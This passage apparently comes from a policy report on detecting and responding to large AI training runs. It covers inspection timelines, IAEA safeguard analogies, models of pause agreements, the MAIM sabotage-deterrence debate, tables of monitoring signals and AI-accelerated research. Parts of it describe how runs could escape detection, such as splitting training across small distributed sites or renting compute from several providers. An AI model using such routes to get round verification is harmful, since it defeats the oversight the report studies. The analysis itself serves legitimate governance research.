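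The closest precedent for an inspection is an assessment of Anthropic by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small team spent 11 weeks examining whether AI was speeding up the company's research. The team reviewed internal data on models, computing and staff, and interviewed about 15 employees. Anthropic had agreed to the assessment, and the question was harder than whether a training run was under way, so an inspection of one site could be quicker, or much slower if the developer resisted. Outsiders may also learn only part of the result. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers.

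Trade measures take longer and mostly affect later runs. Nvidia introduced the H800 for China in March 2023, after the United States banned sales of the company's best chips there. The United States banned the H800 seven months later. Chips already in China kept working, and DeepSeek pretrained V3 on H800s.

Sabotage has no comparable public precedent, and it matters here mainly as a threat.

| Response | Nearest precedent | Reaction time |
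|---|---|---|
| Private inquiry | 30 days to answer under the 2024 US proposal | About a month |
| Inspection | METR's 11 weeks at Anthropic; about five weeks for nuclear inspectors to reach Iran's Fordow site in 2009 | One to three months; days if inspectors already work there |
| Public protest | Objections to xAI's turbines in Memphis, which did not stop Grok 3 | Days to publish; a year or more to have any effect |
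| Trade measures | US ban on the H800 | About seven months |
| Matching capacity | Four months for xAI's first Memphis cluster; two years for a typical American site | Four months to two years; weeks with spare chips |
| Sabotage | None for a training run | No estimate |

Some responses have to follow one another. A government that wants proof before it restricts trade might need 11 weeks for an inspection and then seven months for the restrictions. That adds up to more than nine months, longer than the 8.6 months that Epoch AI's figures imply for the longest useful training run.

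### Deadlines in nuclear safeguards

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) bases its inspectors' deadlines for detecting cheating on how fast a state could turn nuclear material into a weapon. It starts with the approximate amount of material that might be enough for a bomb, which is 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. It then estimates the conversion time, which is how long the state would need to turn that material into finished metal parts. The estimate assumes the worst case, in which the state has already built the necessary factories, tested the process and made the other parts of the weapon.

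The conversion times below appear in both the 2001 and 2022 editions of the IAEA's glossary. The detection goals come from the 2001 edition.

| Material | Conversion time | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7 to 10 days | One month |
| The same, as oxides or other pure compounds | 1 to 3 weeks | One month |
| The same, in irradiated fuel | 1 to 3 months | Three months |
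| Uranium with less than 20% uranium-235 | 3 to 12 months | One year |

The one-month goal is longer than the conversion times for the most dangerous materials, so a state that took plutonium metal just after an inspection might finish the weapon parts before the next inspection. The IAEA also accepts that its checks can miss losses. When it plans checks of a site's material accounts, it aims for a 90% chance of detecting a loss for high assurance and 20% for low assurance. It usually limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%.

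An inspector could apply the same method to a cluster. Suppose an agreement prohibited runs of more than 10^26 operations, and a site had 100,000 H100s working at 40% of their theoretical speed. The site could reach the limit in:

10^26 operations / (100,000 × 4 × 10^14 operations per second) ≈ 29 days

With 10,000 chips, it would take about 290 days. The inspector could therefore check small sites much less often than large ones.

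The comparison also fails because the computing needed for a given level of AI capability keeps falling, while a bomb needs about as much plutonium now as it did in 2001. If algorithms improve threefold a year, a run that takes 29 days now would take about 10 days next year and 3 days the year after on the same chips, and detection deadlines would have to shrink as fast. Another difference is that nobody has established how much computing makes a model dangerous, and 10^26 operations is only a common legal threshold.

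Inspectors can detect missing plutonium by measuring what is left, but counting chips would not reveal that a cluster has switched from serving customers to training. The developer can also copy or use a checkpoint before the run ends, so there may be no clear finishing date from which to calculate how early a rival needs warning.

### A response window that shrinks

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, works backwards from the day a secret project would overtake a rival that has stopped. In the model, two countries agree to pause AI development, and the one that is six months behind secretly resumes. Unless the pause is about to end anyway, the leader keeps its lead only if:

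detection delay + response delay < catch-up time

A follower that starts cheating at the beginning of the pause takes 12 months to catch up. This is longer than the six-month gap because the follower makes most of its progress by adopting the leader's advances, and fewer are left to adopt as it gets closer. But both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so a follower that starts cheating later can move faster. The catch-up time falls to 8.61 months if the cheating starts one year into the pause and 5.74 months if it starts two years in. Detecting the cheating ten months after it starts would therefore be early enough at the beginning of the pause but too late a year in.

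Monitoring doesn't have to catch most cheating to deter it. In Gan's main example, a 32% chance of timely detection is enough to make cheating no better than complying. A government that wanted the IAEA's 90% chance would need much faster monitoring. By Gan's formula, it would have to detect cheating in about 5.2 months on average at the start of the pause, and in 2.5 months after two years.

The example also assumes that the leader can respond immediately. Even then, after 18.9 months the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs more than the agreement is worth. If the response took 11 weeks, the length of METR's assessment, that point would come after about nine months. Gan chose the countries' gains and losses for illustration, so the exact figures mean little. It is more reliable that a slower response brings that point forward, because any delay uses up part of a window that is already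 shrinking.

### The dispute over deterrence

In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that states could deter one another from racing to superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. Each would threaten to sabotage a rival's project if it became too dangerous. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Their main example of what would trigger sabotage is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human involvement. Hendrycks expects a recursion to take months and be visible to rivals, leaving them time to act.

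*Refining MAIM*, an April 2025 essay published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) but representing only the views of its author, David Abecassis, argues that this trigger comes far too late. A recursion might move too fast for a rival to identify it and respond. It may also have no clear beginning, because AI speeds up research gradually and a state can advance in steps that are each too small to justify an attack. Abecassis also sees a circular problem, because states are supposed to use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, but without inspections they can't tell when to carry out the threat. He prefers triggers that rivals can monitor earlier, such as advanced chip manufacturing or the concentration of chips in data centres, and accepts that this would delay some of AI's benefits.

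Outsiders can often see a large data centre a year ahead but seldom see a training run at all, so the evidence on timing supports an earlier trigger. But a data centre is weak evidence of what its owner intends. Jason Ross Arnold, writing in AI Frontiers, fears both false alarms and missed advances. The United States might see China stockpiling chips and prepare to attack, when China only planned a national cloud service. Or it might miss a new model design that needs few chips, as it may have with DeepSeek. Arnold also expects progress to come in spurts and across many laboratories. A state that suspects a breakthrough would then have to choose between waiting for better evidence and acting on what it has.

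Satellite images of a new data centre are good evidence of a violation if the rule prohibits the data centre itself. If the rule prohibits certain training runs instead, a new data centre is only a hint, and most such hints will be false alarms. The MIRI essay's alternative is closer to a ban on data centres, which would be very expensive and would come too late for the clusters that already exist.

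Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) defend the proposal in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They say that most projections give a recursion months to years to produce superintelligence, and that if it proved faster, the same inspections would let states agree on earlier triggers. They also argue that a threat can work without an exact trigger. American generals have never specified how damaging a cyberattack would have to be to bring a nuclear response, and no rival seems willing to test the limit. They reply that the race to superintelligence creates the danger of misread signals with or without MAIM, which may be true but doesn't give anyone more warning.

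Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, point out that nuclear deterrence relies on an event everyone can recognise, a missile launch, and that AI development has no equivalent. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, is more sympathetic to the case for deterrence on timing. If AI progress is very fast, China may not notice an American breakthrough in time. If it is very slow, the United States may never gain a decisive lead, so China has less reason to attack. If the pace is in between, with progress unfolding over months to years, China probably has time to notice and respond. Delaney estimates a chance of about 25% that this kind of deterrence delays AI by at least six months. He multiplies a 70% chance that China expects to lose nearly all its power, a 60% chance that it then acts, and a 60% chance that the United States backs down.

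A precise trigger may also miss the danger it is meant to detect. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports that the researchers interviewed disagreed about whether such lines would work. One said that the more concrete a line is, the less it has to do with the risk of an intelligence explosion.

A recent case suggests that even a well-informed observer may be slow to recognise that a company has reached a trigger. Anthropic has an early warning threshold for the risks of automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that the company's models of 15 July had already crossed this threshold. METR saw extensive confidential data and published the review on 5 November, 113 days after that date. A warning that slow would arrive after a three-month recursion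 had ended, or with about eight months left in a year-long one.

Critics of a trigger at automated research have the stronger argument on timing. The two sides disagree less about earlier triggers, which Hendrycks and Khoja allow for and the MIRI essay calls essential. Any such arrangement may also be temporary. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) predicts that better hardware and algorithms will gradually weaken it, presumably because dangerous projects would then need less equipment and be harder to find.

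### Warning left for each signal

The table applies the warning formula to the earlier hypothetical run, which lasts 90 days and leads to a release 45 days later. The deadline is the end of the run. The last column lists the responses a rival could complete by then, allowing 30 days for an inquiry, 77 for an inspection, 210 for trade measures and at least 120 for new capacity. It omits sabotage and protest, the latter because it is always possible. The first four rows assume the run begins as soon as a new site or its chips are ready.

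| Signal | Observer needed | Lead time | Reporting delay | Resolution for start and end | Responses still possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air permit application | Anyone, where posted | One to two years | Days to weeks | Start: about 27 months; end: none | All, though new capacity only if built quickly |
| Chip orders and sales | Anyone | A year before to a month after | About a month for quarterly results | Start: earliest quarter or half-year; end: none | From all of them to only an inquiry |
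| Satellite image of a finished roof | Anyone | Three to eight months | Days to weeks | Start: earliest date, within about five months; end: none | Inquiry, inspection, sometimes the others |
| Thermal image of a new hall | Anyone who can buy one | About zero | Days to weeks | Start: earliest date, between two images; end: none | Inquiry, perhaps inspection |
| Cloud reservation | Provider, or a regulator it informs | Weeks to months | None for the provider | Days if the rental is for one run | Inquiry, inspection |
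| Job log, chip counters or chip probe | Provider or verifier | Seconds after the start | Seconds | Seconds, for each job | Inquiry, inspection |
| Fast power meter | Verifier or power supplier | Up to three hours after | Minutes to hours | About ten minutes; cannot date the end of post-training | Inquiry, inspection |
| Utility and grid data | Utility, or a government with access | Minutes to days after | Days with a warrant; 16 months in Dominion's case | Seconds to an hour for a jump in load of unknown cause | Inquiry, perhaps inspection |
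| EU notice | European Commission | From 46 days before to 32 days after, in the earlier examples | Up to two weeks | Poor for both | Inquiry, inspection if early |
| Developer's announcement | Anyone | Months before to months after | None once public | Often to the month | Inquiry and inspection if early |
| Leak or spy | Whoever receives it | Months before, or never | Hours to years | A day to several months | Depends on the date |
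| Model release | Anyone | 135 days after | 45 days after the end | Only a latest date for each | None for this run |

If a verifier detected a 90-day training run with a fast power meter, an 11-week inspection would finish about 13 days before the run ended. If the run lasted only 60 days, the inspection would finish 17 days after it ended. An inspector who already worked at the site could save weeks.

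Air permits give a rival enough time for almost any response, but the rival would know only which building to act against, and would have little idea of when a training run would start there or whose it would be.

### Using early signals to direct later monitoring

The IAEA starts planning how to monitor a nuclear plant long before it opens. States must send preliminary information as soon as they decide to build one, and the IAEA uses the design to choose where to take measurements. Permits and satellite images could provide similar early information for planning how to monitor AI data centres.

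At Abilene, a verifier with an agreement could have used the 16 months between land clearing and the first building starting operation to negotiate access, install a fast power meter and vet the inspectors. It could then have recorded the first hall's power use before any large training began, to help set an alarm threshold. If this preparation halved the 77 days for an inspection, an inspection of a 90-day run would finish about 51 days before the run ended, instead of 13.

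Early signals also reduce false alarms by showing which sites are big enough to host a large training run. With a daily test like the one Kimpson and colleagues simulated, each site would produce a false alarm about once in 1,000 days. If one large run starts every 100 days, a verifier watching 100 sites would get about ten false alarms for every real run. If only ten of those sites could host such a run, watching just those ten would reduce that to about one.

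The same approach can help a rival that has no access, though less. The rival can order more frequent images once a roof is finished, and follow leaks and executives' remarks more closely after a large chip delivery. Neither event produces an activity signal by itself.

This approach can also focus attention on the wrong site. OpenAI may have done most of GPT-5.5's pretraining somewhere other than Abilene, in which case a meter at Abilene would have missed it. A verifier therefore needs a fairly complete list of large sites before it can safely ignore small ones.

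### Runs without a new site or a new base model

For later runs at an existing site, the only signals that appear before the run starts are reservations, legal notices, announcements and leaks. A company that owns its chips doesn't need a reservation. As companies build more clusters, a growing share of runs will probably start at existing sites.

A developer can also make a model much more capable through RL, as OpenAI did with o3, and monitoring power use for the rhythm of pretraining might not reveal it. The MIRI essay adds that developers can extend a finished model's abilities, sometimes in ways they did not foresee, with software that helps it act on its own. This may not require a large run, so an agreement to monitor only large runs would give no warning of it.

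### Training across several sites

Developers can also divide a run among distant sites, so that no single site has to be very large. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* examines a 10 GW run across 23 sites in the eastern United States, connected by 4,800 kilometres of optical fibre. Each site would be near a gas power plant with 300 to 800 MW of spare capacity. The sites would exchange results after every batch, as the chips in a single cluster do.

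The exchange has to be quick because the run takes about 1.8 million steps in 100 days, or one every 4.8 seconds. A signal takes about 24 milliseconds to travel the length of the network. With enough fibre, a complete exchange would take about 220 milliseconds. Even if every chip sat idle during the exchange, it would add less than 5% to the training time, or at most five days. Epoch AI estimates that the network would cost $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres.

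Epoch AI still expects companies to prefer single campuses when they can get enough power. Spreading a run across distant sites adds engineering work and points of failure, requires permits in several states, and may not provide the faster connections that future training methods could need. Epoch AI expects developers to spread their clusters mainly at scales above 10 GW, but some have already spread training at smaller scales. Google trained Gemini 2.5 across several nearby buildings, and Nvidia has tested training a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart.

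A 10 GW run of this kind would be hard to hide. Each site would be at least 30 times larger than the 10 MW at which satellite images reliably reveal a data centre, and the fibre would need its own permits. The sites might also pause together about every five seconds. These pauses are too slow for the simulated power detector in its present form, but grid operators' synchrophasors could record them. Chaudhary and colleagues proposed a measure of shared fluctuations on which 23 unrelated sites would score 0.04 and 23 sites with a correlation of 0.8 would score 0.81.

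A training run split across smaller sites would be harder to detect. Ten sites with 10,000 H100s each could together do roughly the work of a 100,000-chip cluster, and each would be close to the limit of what satellites can reliably find. A verifier metering one site would see only a tenth of the run, which might be small enough to be legal. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that distributed training, like better algorithms, could make verification much harder. A developer trying to avoid attention could build several such sites or rent them from different providers, and signs of construction would then give a rival little early warning.

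### Faster AI research

METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Lorica reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

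Faster progress can shorten training runs, because a run that starts too early uses outdated methods. If algorithms improved ninefold a year instead of threefold (twice the rate on the earlier formula's logarithmic scale), the best run length would fall from 8.6 months to 4.8. Over METR's full range, it would go from 8.0 months down to 3.4. This calculation is rough, because METR measured one company's progress on certain tasks rather than the efficiency of algorithms. The largest runs probably last three to four months now, so only the upper end of METR's range would force developers to shorten them.

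Faster AI development leaves a rival less time to react. A developer that works twice as fast makes as much progress during a 77-day inspection as it used to make in 154 days. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation would reach superintelligence within a year. A rival that responded by building a new data centre at the usual American pace would open it about a year too late.
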